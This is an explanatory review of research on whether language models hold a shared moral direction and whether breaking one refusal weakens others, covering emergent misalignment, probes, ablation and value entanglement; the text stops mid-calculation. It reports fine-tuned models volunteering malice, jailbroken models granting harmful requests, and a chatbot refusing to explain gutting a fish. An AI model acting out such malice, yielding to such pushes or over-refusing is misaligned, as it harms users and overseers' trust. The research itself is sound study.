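# Do language models share one "good versus bad" direction, and does breaking one refusal weaken the rest?

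## The hypothesis and what it predicts

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Developers turn it into a chatbot with further training, part of which teaches it to refuse requests such as writing insults to send to a classmate or a letter that would trick pensioners out of their savings. Insults and fraud have little in common on the surface, and it is an open question how much the two refusals share inside the network.

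The hypothesis is that a language model learns a single internal notion of good and bad from the moral judgments in its training text, and applies it to cruelty, theft, lying and whatever else people praise or blame. Suppose a user talks the model out of refusing to write insults, then asks it for help with a fraud. If both refusals depend on the same judgment that the user wants something bad, the user has already weakened that judgment, and the model will give in on the fraud more easily than it would have at the start. If each refusal had its own safeguard, the earlier success would make no difference.

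The push can come in a conversation and last only as long as the conversation, or it can come through fine-tuning, a further round of training that permanently changes the network's weights (the numbers it has learned). The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an informal experiment close to the case of the insults. Chatbots from major laboratories that avoid swearing even where it is plainly appropriate behaved badly in other ways once a prompt got them to swear, without any fine-tuning. However, the post's preferred explanation is that the chatbot slips into a different character, which is a rival to the hypothesis.

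### Why a model might learn a single notion of "bad"

People call theft, cruelty and lying wrong, and in novels and news reports all three tend to lead to anger, excuses and punishment. A network trained only to predict the next word can use this regularity. With one internal quantity for "people will disapprove of this", it can predict the same words of blame after a theft, a beating or a lie without learning each connection separately. This is a reason to expect the network to represent different kinds of wrongdoing in partly the same way. It doesn't show how much they overlap, because a network with billions of weights also has room for separate notions, and moral texts disagree about plenty of conduct.

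The idea has no single author, but several of its clearest statements date from early 2025. Researchers had reported that models they fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result called emergent misalignment. The blogger thezvi collected reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, guessed that such a model has a "central good-evil discriminator" and that the fine-tuning had retrained the model to be evil. Ben Hoffman argued that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for both code and conduct, and that a system that compresses human text will exploit the overlap. A commenter called Gallabytes wrote of "a good basin and a bad basin", with everything correlated, at least for current models.

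The commentators made these guesses in the days after a surprising result, and Yudkowsky called his own extremely speculative. They also disagreed about what the single notion is. Karl Smith thought it might be the narrower notion of what is good for the user, because the misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for bad code. thezvi preferred "anti-normativity", which means breaking norms because they are norms, and regarded normativity as distinct from good and bad.

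### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together three claims:

1. The moral domains share a representation. The model tracks good and bad in cruelty, theft, lying and the rest along one direction, or along directions with a large common part.
2. Refusal depends on that representation. Change it, and the model refuses more or less often.
3. A push in one domain therefore moves the others. A model that loses its refusals about insults loses some of its refusals about fraud.

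Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A model might represent good and bad along a single direction in every domain, because it needs to in order to predict how the judge in a novel will treat the thief. Its refusals might still depend on something else, such as learned associations between particular topics and a stock apology. A researcher could then read the moral status of any text from the model's internal state, and could erase that information without removing a single refusal. Persuading this model to write insults would not make it more likely to help a fraudster. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, makes a similar point about good behaviour in general: a model may have a concept of goodness without that concept driving what it does.

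If a model uses one mechanism for all refusals, breaking refusal in one domain could also weaken it in others, even without a shared moral representation. Spread alone therefore doesn't show that such a representation exists.

Early results show that a chatbot's moral opinions can affect what it refuses to do. *Ethics based refusals without ethics based refusal training* fine-tuned a chatbot to assert that certain things are bad, once from a Catholic worldview and once from that of an invented religion, without training it to refuse. Under some conditions, the chatbot still became more likely to refuse to help with those things. The experiment doesn't show whether the refusals came from one general notion of bad or from many separate opinions.

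The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of training in one domain spread to others. *some generalizations of emergent misalignment* gives preliminary evidence for the positive version of the prediction: training on good answers in bioethics improved a model's answers on environmental policy. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* raises the contrary possibility that training a model to comply with harmful requests teaches it a shallow habit that doesn't work outside the training domain and leaves much of its harmlessness in place.

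### Directions, probes and ablation

Researchers have to look inside the network to test the claims about representation. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of numbers called its activation. The smallest model examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has 16 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies, such as whether a text describes good or bad conduct. The projection of an activation x on a direction d of length 1 measures how far x lies along d. It is the dot product x · d, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

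The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on many texts about good conduct and many about bad conduct, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

d = mean(good) − mean(bad)

Dividing d by its own length then gives it length 1.

The usual alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for one group of texts and low for the other. The list of weights is a direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes at every layer, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. A probe with 64 examples and 2,049 numbers to fit can sort sentences correctly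 and still point in a partly arbitrary direction, so Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 random resamples of its data and measured how much its direction varied.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product. A value of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.3 is therefore too large to be chance, even though two such directions mostly differ.

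Probes and cosines describe what the activations contain. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, and for that researchers intervene. In ablation they remove a direction by subtracting the projection:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

After ablation, x′ · d is zero, so the activation has no component along d. For example, if x = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the projection is 3 and x′ = (0, 4). If refusals disappear after the ablation, they depended on d in some way. Refusals can survive either because they did not depend on d or because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Soligo (2025) ablated one direction in models that had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, and the models stopped behaving maliciously.

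Even a successful intervention on a direction explains only part of how a model represents a trait. Qureshi (2026), summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, whose group reported emergent misalignment, compares such a direction to a dial. It turns a trait up or down but does not explain the model's full conception of something as complex as evil.

Language models learn to refuse late in training. They are first trained on raw text, after which they will continue a scam letter about as readily as a recipe. Developers then train the model on examples in which an assistant declines harmful requests. Next, human raters or another model score its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This process rewards refusals but doesn't specify how the network should produce them. The network might connect refusal to a notion of bad it already learned from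 the raw text, or it might develop a new detector for the kinds of request in the examples.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A direction's meaning depends on the contrast a researcher used to compute it. Writers on the subject often treat five properties as one, though each has its own contrast.

| Property | The question it answers | The contrast that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral salience | Is the text about morality at all? | Moral text against neutral text |
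| Moral valence | Is the conduct in the text good or bad? | Good conduct against bad conduct |
| Harmfulness | Would an answer to this request help someone do harm? | Harmful requests against harmless ones |
| Refusal | Will the model decline? | Requests the model refuses against requests it answers |
| Malicious persona | Is the model writing as a character who means harm? | A misaligned fine-tuned model against its aligned counterpart |

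The hypothesis is about moral valence, meaning whether something is good or bad. Reblitz-Richardson's probes contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, so they measure moral salience, meaning whether a sentence concerns morality at all. A murder and a rescue may score alike on them. Even if all six probes had pointed the same way, that would have shown only that the model has one direction for moral subject matter. It might still have had separate good-versus-bad directions for cruelty and theft.

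The other properties can also occur separately. A request to summarise the history of a massacre is harmless although it concerns very bad conduct, and a question about making a poison can be harmful without containing any praise or blame. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a case in which the chatbot Llama 2 declined, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish. The malicious persona differs from a willingness to grant harmful requests. The abstract of the original work on emergent misalignment, reproduced by thezvi, distinguishes models trained on insecure code from jailbroken ones. A jailbreak is any prompt or modification that makes a safety-trained model answer requests it learned to refuse. Jailbroken models grant harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models volunteered malice in reply to innocent questions.

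### How far a push in one domain carries

If two domains have partly similar directions, simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let a be the direction for insults and b the direction for fraud, both of length 1 and both pointing from "bad" towards "acceptable". A push of 4 units along a turns the activation x into x + 4a. Its projection on b becomes

(x + 4a) · b = x · b + 4(a · b)

and a · b is the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0, the projection for fraud does not move. With a cosine of 0.5 it moves by 2 units, and with a cosine of 1 by the full 4.

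A shift of 2 units changes the model's response only if the model was already close to complying. Suppose it answers any request whose projection is above zero, and that a request for help with blatant fraud is at −3 and one for help with an exaggerated CV is at −1. A shift of 2 moves the fraud request to −1, where the model still refuses, and the CV request to +1, where it helps. With a shift of 4, it helps with both. Partial sharing therefore predicts that borderline refusals weaken first and that refusals of blatant requests may not change, so a test of only extreme requests could miss the effect.

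Measured cosines can be well below 0.5. Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of 0.26 between the six moral categories, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of concepts unrelated to morality. At a cosine of 0.26, a push of 4 units in one domain moves another by about 1 unit. At 0.013, the same push moves it by about 0.05. These figures are only illustrations, because they concern moral salience in models that had not been trained to refuse.

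The effect also depends on the direction of the push. Suppose each domain's direction is the sum of a common part and its own remainder, the remainders are unrelated to each other, and every pair of domains has cosine c. A push of 4 units along the common direction then moves every domain by 4√c. With c = 0.26, that is about 2 units, twice as far as an equal push along another domain's direction would move it. A researcher who steers a model along the common direction should therefore see wider effects than a user who argues only about insults.

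This arithmetic applies at one layer and is a first approximation, because later layers transform activations nonlinearly and fine-tuning can change the directions themselves.

### Rival explanations

Other mechanisms could produce the same spread. The model might use one refusal mechanism for every forbidden topic, whatever the reason for the ban. An arbitrary prohibition would help distinguish this from a moral direction, and thezvi suggested teaching a model during safety training never to use the word "Shibboleth", then fine-tuning it on malicious code. If the model starts using the word as well as behaving badly, that favours a shared refusal mechanism, whereas a lapse in only the moral prohibitions favours a moral direction.

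*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a related explanation, that the fine-tuned model has only lost its inhibitions and moved back towards the raw text predictor. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report evidence against this as a full explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They observed emergent misalignment in models without safety training, which had no trained inhibitions to lose.

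A second rival explanation is that the model changes persona and starts to write as a different character. Evans told 80,000 Hours that an assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise ethical would be a very strange personality, which the training text hardly contains, while characters who are bad all round are familiar. Traits unrelated to good and bad would favour this account if they appeared alongside the bad behaviour, because a good-versus-bad direction does not predict them. In one such case that Evans described, models his team had trained only to answer with obsolete bird names sometimes behaved as if they lived in the 19th century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views on women.

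The spread might also depend on similarity to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that fine-tuning affected the answer to a prompt less if the prompt's activation had been farther from the fine-tuning data beforehand. A smooth decline with distance, regardless of the prompt's moral content, would favour similarity, while a jump to distant prompts that share only their immorality with the training data would favour a moral direction.

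The explanations can combine. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* combines two of them when it says that making a persona evil in one respect makes it evil in others "by influencing the evil vector".

### Two tests from a sceptic

Double, a forum commenter who doubted that emergent misalignment reveals any unified representation of goodness, proposed two experiments. In the first, a researcher fine-tunes a model on malicious code in Arabic and then questions it in Arabic. Double reasoned that if Arabic texts tended to approve of subjugating women, sexism would not count as bad in Arabic, so the misaligned model should not turn sexist there as it does in English. In the second, a researcher takes a model trained only on documents from before 1900, teaches it to approve of murder, and checks whether it also becomes more supportive of imperialism and more opposed to women's rights. Double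 predicted that neither experiment would show a unified representation of goodness.

Both experiments test a stronger claim than the hypothesis. A model could have a single good-versus-bad direction that reflects the opinions in its training texts. A model trained on Victorian books would represent some things as good that readers now condemn, and pushing it towards "bad" would turn it against Victorian virtues. A test of the hypothesis itself would check whether the push turned the model against those virtues in every domain at once.

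No one appears to have published either experiment as Double described it. The closest to the language test is *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, which fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models, on insecure text in English only and then questioned the models in eight languages, including Portuguese, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The models became misaligned in all eight, but more strongly in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with what looked like a shared misalignment direction. This is evidence that several languages share some of the same internal mechanisms. But because the bad examples were all in English, the study cannot show whether examples in another language would teach the models a different standard of bad.

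Work on harmful requests suggests the opposite. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in languages with little training text connect only weakly to the geometry that safety training produces in English. This evidence is correlational and concerns harmfulness rather than a malicious persona, so both findings can be right.

The historical test has recently become practical. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, and warned that it reflects the values of that text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same on a much smaller scale with Polish text from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question", one of its models continued with the antisemitic stereotype of the tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

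Neither project has reported an attempt to induce emergent misalignment. Talkie would need some care as a test subject because a few facts from after 1930 leaked into its training text, and a present-day chatbot judged its answers during its conversational training, which may have introduced present-day values. Levine and colleagues also built a twin with the same architecture, trained on the modern web. Fine-tuning the two base models on the same bad examples would show how much of the resulting "badness" comes from their original training text.

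## What probes find: one moral direction or several

Researchers were looking for a moral direction before chatbots became popular. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues searched for one in BERT, an early Google language model trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. They put 54 verbs into question templates such as "Should I ...?" and "Is it okay to ...?". The verbs were positive (congratulate, smile), negative (murder, steal) or neutral (go, become). They represented each question as an embedding, a single vector that summarises the activations for a whole sentence, and then averaged the embeddings for each verb.

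They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first component, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first component, m, accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and they took it as the moral direction. They scored a phrase with embedding u by computing u · m, rescaled so that "killing people" scored −1. "Killing time" scored +0.4 and "helping a thief" −0.2. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no judgments of 29 participants in Darmstadt, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Some scores differed greatly from people's judgments. For example, "eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing", although most online participants approved of it.

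Schramowski and colleagues concluded that the model's geometry reflects social norms in its training text. They did not claim that BERT understands morality, and they warned against using the scores as moral advice. They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, which reduced the share of prompts that led to a very toxic continuation from 9.82% to 1.17%. The filter did not change GPT-2's activations, so this result is not evidence that a model acts on such a direction.

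The verbs came mostly from an earlier study's lists of very positive and very negative actions, so they differed mainly in how good or bad they were, and the first component was likely to pick that up. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for only about 15% of the variance and correlated moderately or not at all with human judgments. BERT's embeddings therefore contain a direction that ranks actions roughly as people do, but it isn't a dominant axis for verbs in general.

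The result also does not show that the moral domains share a direction, because lying, stealing and killing all went into one calculation, which could return only one first component. If each domain had its own direction and these directions overlapped modestly, the first component would lie near their average and could still rank all three acts below "smile".

### Six directions instead of one

To test for sharing, a researcher has to compute a direction for each domain separately and compare them. Reblitz-Richardson did this with the six probes, one for each concern (or "foundation") in Moral Foundations Theory, and named three possible outcomes:

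- Collapse: all six directions nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1. The model detects that a text concerns morality and makes no further distinction.
- Isolation: the directions are at right angles, with cosines close to 0, as if each foundation had its own slot.
- Integration: the directions differ but overlap.

The three models came from the OLMo family of Ai2, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models at many stages of training. Two have the ordinary design, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The third sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. All three are base models, trained to predict text but not to refuse requests.

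The result was integration. In the middle layers of the smallest model, the mean cosine between pairs was about 0.26. At layer 7, the pairs ranged from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). The mean was similar in the model with subnetworks (0.22 to 0.29, depending on the layer) and slightly lower in the 7-billion-parameter model (0.19 to 0.24).

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five "effective dimensions", meaning that five principal components are needed to account for 90% of the variation among them. This adds almost no evidence for separate moral domains. The calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions, after which five is the largest possible answer, and six random directions also give five. The low cosines between the directions rule out collapse. The paper treats the five dimensions as ruling it out, but this is doubtful,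 because subtracting the average removes the part that six nearly identical directions would share, and the small differences left over could still spread across five dimensions.

### What a cosine of 0.26 means

A cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, which looks close to a right angle. To see how much the directions share, take six vectors v₁ to v₆ of length 1 and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. Their sum s leans equally towards all six, so it can serve as the common axis. Then

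v₁ · s = 1 + 5c

s · s = 6(1 + 5c)

and the share of v₁'s squared length that lies along the common axis is

(v₁ · s)² / (s · s) = (1 + 5c)/6

With c = 0.26 this is 0.38, so about 38% of each direction lies along the common axis and 62% is specific to the foundation. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the first principal component of the six directions, this time without subtracting the average, accounts for 0.379 of their squared length. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not separate evidence of sharing, because the first component's share is another way of expressing the mean cosine.

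The 38% also slightly overstates the common part. Each vector helps to define the axis, so even six unrelated vectors would have a sixth of their squared length along it. As more domains with the same overlap were added, the share would fall towards c, which is 26%.

| Six directions | Mean cosine | Share along the common axis |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 17% |
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral texts | 0.013 | 18% |
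| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral texts | 0.26 | 38% |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral texts | 0.53 | 61% |
| Identical | 1 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The two non-moral rows are control experiments by Reblitz-Richardson. The second shows that a study can easily produce a common direction by accident. All six of its probes contrast their texts with the same 40 neutral statements, so every direction points away from those statements, and the directions overlap even though the concepts are largely unrelated. The moral probes avoid this because each moral sentence has its own neutral counterpart.

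### How much weight the number can bear

The six non-moral concepts in the control were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their cosine of 0.013 shows that the method doesn't create overlap by itself. It is weaker evidence that morality is special, because there was little reason to expect tense and topic to share a direction, whereas the six moral foundations are all parts of one subject. Six kinds of illness or sport would have been a stricter comparison.

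Reblitz-Richardson singles out emotion as an alternative explanation. Sentences about betrayal or cruelty are more upsetting than their neutral twins, so the common part could be a response to any emotionally charged text. A single sentiment probe can't settle this. A proper test would need several kinds of emotional but non-moral text, each with its own neutral twins, and the study did not run one.

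Much of the overlap between the directions may also come from vocabulary. At the first layer, where activations still depend mostly on the individual words, the probes already sorted at least 94% of the test sentences correctly, and the mean cosine was 0.22. The directions at that layer were less stable when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the data, but little of the overlap seems to depend on processing in later layers.

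The true overlap could be well above 0.26. The data set, which a chatbot wrote from hand-written examples, is small, and the resulting noise in the directions pulls cosines towards zero. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors were independent, a true overlap of 0.41 would appear as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41, or 0.26. The measured overlap also depends on the method. Using the difference of means instead of probe weights raised the mean cosine at the first layer from 0.22 to 0.41. A mean cosine of 0.41 would put about half of each direction along the common axis.

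Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the directions from a second data set of 30 short vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, five for each foundation. The care directions from the two data sets had a cosine of only 0.19, and the matching cosines for the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Different foundations within the original data set were more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method. This is partly because five vignettes give a very noisy direction. Another reason may be that moral sentences written by the same chatbot resemble one another in ways unrelated to morality.

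Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 types of dilemma to check whether the directions capture anything general. Each type sets two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with about 4% for pairs of foundations not involved in the dilemma. The foundation directions do carry over to new kinds of text, but they account for only a small part of each dilemma's direction.

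### A stricter contrast

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared moral wrongs with breaches of convention instead of with neutral text. This contrast should remove whatever the two have in common, including the fact that someone has broken a norm. They wrote about 200 one-sentence vignettes for each of five foundations (excluding liberty) and for social norms, using a chatbot to expand the psychologists' set and human experts to check the results. They calculated each foundation's direction by subtracting the mean activation for social norms from the mean for that foundation. They did this in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. Half were base models and half were trained to follow instructions.

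Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts lay further along the direction on average than the baseline posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. For authority, the easiest foundation to separate, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen baseline post about 61% of the time in the median base model. For loyalty the figure was 56%, where 50% is chance. These percentages come from whichever layer gave the best separation. They show weaker separation than Yu and colleagues suggest when they describe the foundations as highly separable. Yu and colleagues also see support for theories on which morality has several irreducible parts.

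In 12 of the 14 models, sanctity was separate from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14. In one Llama model, they were 0.07 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Fairness was usually closer to authority than to care. This suggests three clusters, with care and sanctity each on their own and fairness, loyalty and authority together.

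The near-merger of loyalty and authority fits the OLMo results, in which they had the highest cosine of any pair at layer 7. However, a small distance here means only that the direction separating loyalty vignettes from authority vignettes fails to separate the Reddit posts. Loyalty was the hardest foundation to detect, so the small distance could instead come from a poor direction. The two studies disagree about sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson most often found grouped with care.

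Emotional wording is unlikely to explain the differences between these directions. Yu and colleagues scored the vignettes with a standard sentiment word list and found no consistent pattern across the foundations. Loyalty vignettes scored as more positive than vignettes about social norms, and authority vignettes scored as more negative. A word list can miss how upsetting a scene is, so this check is weaker than the control that the OLMo study lacked.

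The foundations are mixtures of narrower concepts. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many narrower features, and found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within care. The directions can also affect what a model writes. In 68 of 70 cases, adding a foundation's direction to the activations changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about that foundation, roughly in proportion to the amount added. The important measurement for the hypothesis is how much adding one foundation's direction changes the answers about the others.

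### When the structure forms

Both studies found the structure in base models, so it can't come from safety training. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a laboratory saves during training, show how early it appears. Reblitz-Richardson followed the smallest OLMo model through its first 36,000 training steps:

| Training step | Mean cosine between foundations | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
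| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The overlap peaks early in training and then declines slowly. The model seems to learn first what moral texts have in common and then how to tell the foundations apart. If further training had kept merging the foundations into one notion, the overlap would have kept rising.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked a moral subspace in a later 7-billion-weight model, OLMo-3, from early pretraining (the initial training on raw text) to the finished chatbot. The subspace is the set of all combinations of three directions, each contrasting moral with neutral text from a different source: short stories about everyday conduct, fables, and one-sentence moral scenarios. After 1,000 steps, the subspace's cosine with its state at the end of pretraining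 was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, then turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757. The cosine stayed there through the later stages of training.

The value of 0.999 is weak evidence, because any quantity that settles ends up close to its final value. The 0.869 after 1,000 steps is more informative and corresponds to about 30 degrees. By this measure, fine-tuning moved the subspace further than pretraining did after its first 1,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson describes the change as a single rotation that reorients the model's moral comprehension without rebuilding it, and the probes remained fully accurate throughout. But fine-tuning a model for conversation may turn many of its directions, and only a comparison with non-moral directions could show that this rotation was related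 to morality.

The effect of later training also varies between developers. Among the 14 models Yu and colleagues studied, later training made care much easier to separate from social norms in the smaller Llama model and made sanctity easier to separate in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen model, it made all five moral foundations harder to separate.

These results support the step of the hypothesis that says predicting text is enough for a model to develop partly overlapping moral directions. They do not show that praise and blame in the text cause the overlap. Descriptions of thefts and beatings also share other content, such as victims, police and injuries, and a model could learn the overlap from that. To isolate the effect of moral judgments, a researcher would have to train one model on the original text and another on a copy with the explicit judgments removed, then compare the cosines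 between each model's moral directions.

### Morality as a subject, and good versus bad

All these contrasts between moral and neutral text measure salience, while the hypothesis is about valence. A small calculation shows how the two mix. Let n be the mean activation for neutral text. Suppose that moral subject matter adds a vector s, that good conduct adds a further vector v, and that bad conduct subtracts v. If a fraction p of the moral sentences describe good conduct, then

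mean(moral) − n = s + (2p − 1)v

With equal numbers of good and bad deeds, p is 0.5 and v cancels out. If all the deeds are bad, the result is s − v, and s and v can't be separated using that direction alone. The OLMo-3 contrast does mix good and bad deeds. Among the pairs Reblitz-Richardson gives to illustrate it, one moral sentence is about a woman who returns excess change and another is about a greedy dog.

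A cosine of 0.26 between such directions could come entirely from s, even if the domains shared nothing in v. A strongly shared v could also go unnoticed if it cancelled out. The contrast used by Yu and colleagues has a similar limit because it compares two kinds of violation. To isolate valence, a researcher would subtract bad conduct from good conduct within each domain, which leaves 2v, and then compare the results across domains.

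BERT's moral direction is closer to valence, because the verbs ranged from good to bad, but it pools the domains. The same is true of a direction that Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found in three chatbots. Shi asked the chatbots whether conduct in various everyday scenarios was acceptable, framing some questions around rules and others around consequences. One direction separated permissible from prohibited conduct, and an almost unrelated one separated the two framings, so a model can represent its verdict separately from the style of reasoning.

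It is less clear that the first direction represents a general notion of good and bad. In one of the models, a probe for permissibility got every test question right, while the model's answers were only 61% correct. The probe may have relied on cues in the wording that the model did not use when it answered. Shi found a related weakness in the probe for reasoning style. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 59% on newly written questions, below the 75% of a simple keyword search.

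Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) come closest to testing valence domain by domain, in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained separate probes on five parts of a moral benchmark (duty, utility, virtue, justice and common sense) in six models, then tested each probe on the other four parts. Probes trained on duty worked partly on virtue, while probes trained on common sense were close to chance on justice. Xu and colleagues take this uneven transfer to disprove a generic good-versus-bad dimension, reasoning that the probes would transfer equally well everywhere if the models had one.

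That conclusion is too strong because the parts of the benchmark test different things, and some don't test good versus bad. In the virtue part, the correct answer depends on whether a character trait fits the behaviour described, so "cruel" is a correct match for a cruel act. Xu and colleagues later found that their probes relied partly on surface features of the question templates, which would make transfer uneven whatever the models represent.

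Accuracy can also mislead because a probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and a probe with the right direction fails if the threshold is wrong for the new texts. Reblitz-Richardson found this with probes for authority and loyalty trained on plain statements. The probes were barely better than chance at classifying narrative dilemmas, but their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time. The failures to transfer between duty, justice and common sense could have the same cause. Cosines between those probes' directions would help distinguish a shifted threshold from a separate notion of good and bad.

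## Whether the shared direction is moral or evaluative in general

English speakers use "good" to describe deeds, sentences and watches, so a model trained on their text might represent all three kinds of goodness in partly the same way. The part that the moral directions share could then represent good versus bad in general, including in grammar, manners and prices. Probes that contrast moral text with neutral text can't test this, because they never compare moral goodness with another kind.

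### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya made that comparison for grammar and price in *Value Entanglement* (2026). They wrote 17 sentences about actions, ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and made four versions of each, from no grammatical errors to four or more. Morality and grammar therefore vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 sentences keeps the actions and varies the price of an irrelevant object. In one version of the kidney donation, the nurse wears a $25 Casio watch, and in another she wears a Patek Philippe.

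One group of people rated how moral the actions in the first set were, another rated the grammar, and the ratings correlated at only 0.05. When the language model Qwen2.5 7B rated the same sentences, its moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46. In the second set, its moral and price ratings correlated at 0.73. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects that contains a grammatical error ("my retirement saving"), while people gave that sentence 4.95. Cho and colleagues call this confusion value entanglement.

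Qwen2.5 7B's moral judgments influence its grammar judgments much more than the reverse. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and hardly at all with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at about 0.7 with people's grammar ratings and at more than 0.4 with their moral ratings. This asymmetry suggests that the model has a strong moral signal that affects its weaker judgments. If it had only one general sense of good and bad, grammatical errors would have lowered its moral ratings too.

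Cho and colleagues tested 31 models and found a significant effect on grammar ratings in 11 and on price ratings in 19. The correlation between moral and price ratings reached 0.89 in the open-weight models OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models showed almost no effect, although the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had a correlation of 0.46 for price. Model size did not predict the effect, but models in the same family tended to show similar effects.

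When Cho and colleagues told the affected models to reason step by step before rating, the grammar effect disappeared in all 11, and the price effect remained significant in only 4 of 19. Some of the unaffected models, including GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before answering by default, which may partly explain why they were unaffected. The entanglement seems to shape quick judgments that a model can correct by reasoning.

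### Morality or pleasantness

Reading about a good deed is usually pleasant, so the models might be responding to pleasantness instead of moral goodness. Reblitz-Richardson's study of the six foundations had no control for emotion, but Cho and colleagues included one when testing their own effect. They wrote morally neutral scenes ranging from pleasant (the first warm day after a long winter) to unpleasant (a rotting rat behind a cupboard), and varied grammar and price as before.

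In the 11 affected models, grammar ratings correlated more strongly with morality (0.37 on average) than with pleasantness (0.18). The price results were mixed. Pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of the 19 affected models, and in Qwen2.5 7B it correlated more strongly with price (0.85) than morality did (0.73). Cho and colleagues conclude that the entanglement reflects moral value specifically, but that is doubtful for this model's price ratings.

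A further test on Qwen2.5 7B gives their conclusion some support. They paired good deeds with bad luck and bad deeds with good luck, which weakened the link between morality and pleasantness without removing it. After they adjusted for pleasantness, morality still correlated at 0.30 with grammar ratings and at 0.46 with price ratings. Both morality and pleasantness therefore seem to affect how this model rates grammar and price.

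### Entanglement in the activations

Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction by subtracting the mean activation for 48 bad actions from the mean for 48 good ones. This contrast measures moral valence without separating the moral domains. They also computed a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and a price direction from expensive and cheap objects. In Qwen2.5 7B, the projections of the 68 sentences on the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75, depending on the layer.

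A high correlation between projections does not require a high cosine between directions. Suppose moral differences spread the sentences out by 10 units along a direction m, and grammatical differences spread them by only 2 units along a direction q at right angles to m. Let the model's grammar direction be

b = 0.2m + 0.98q

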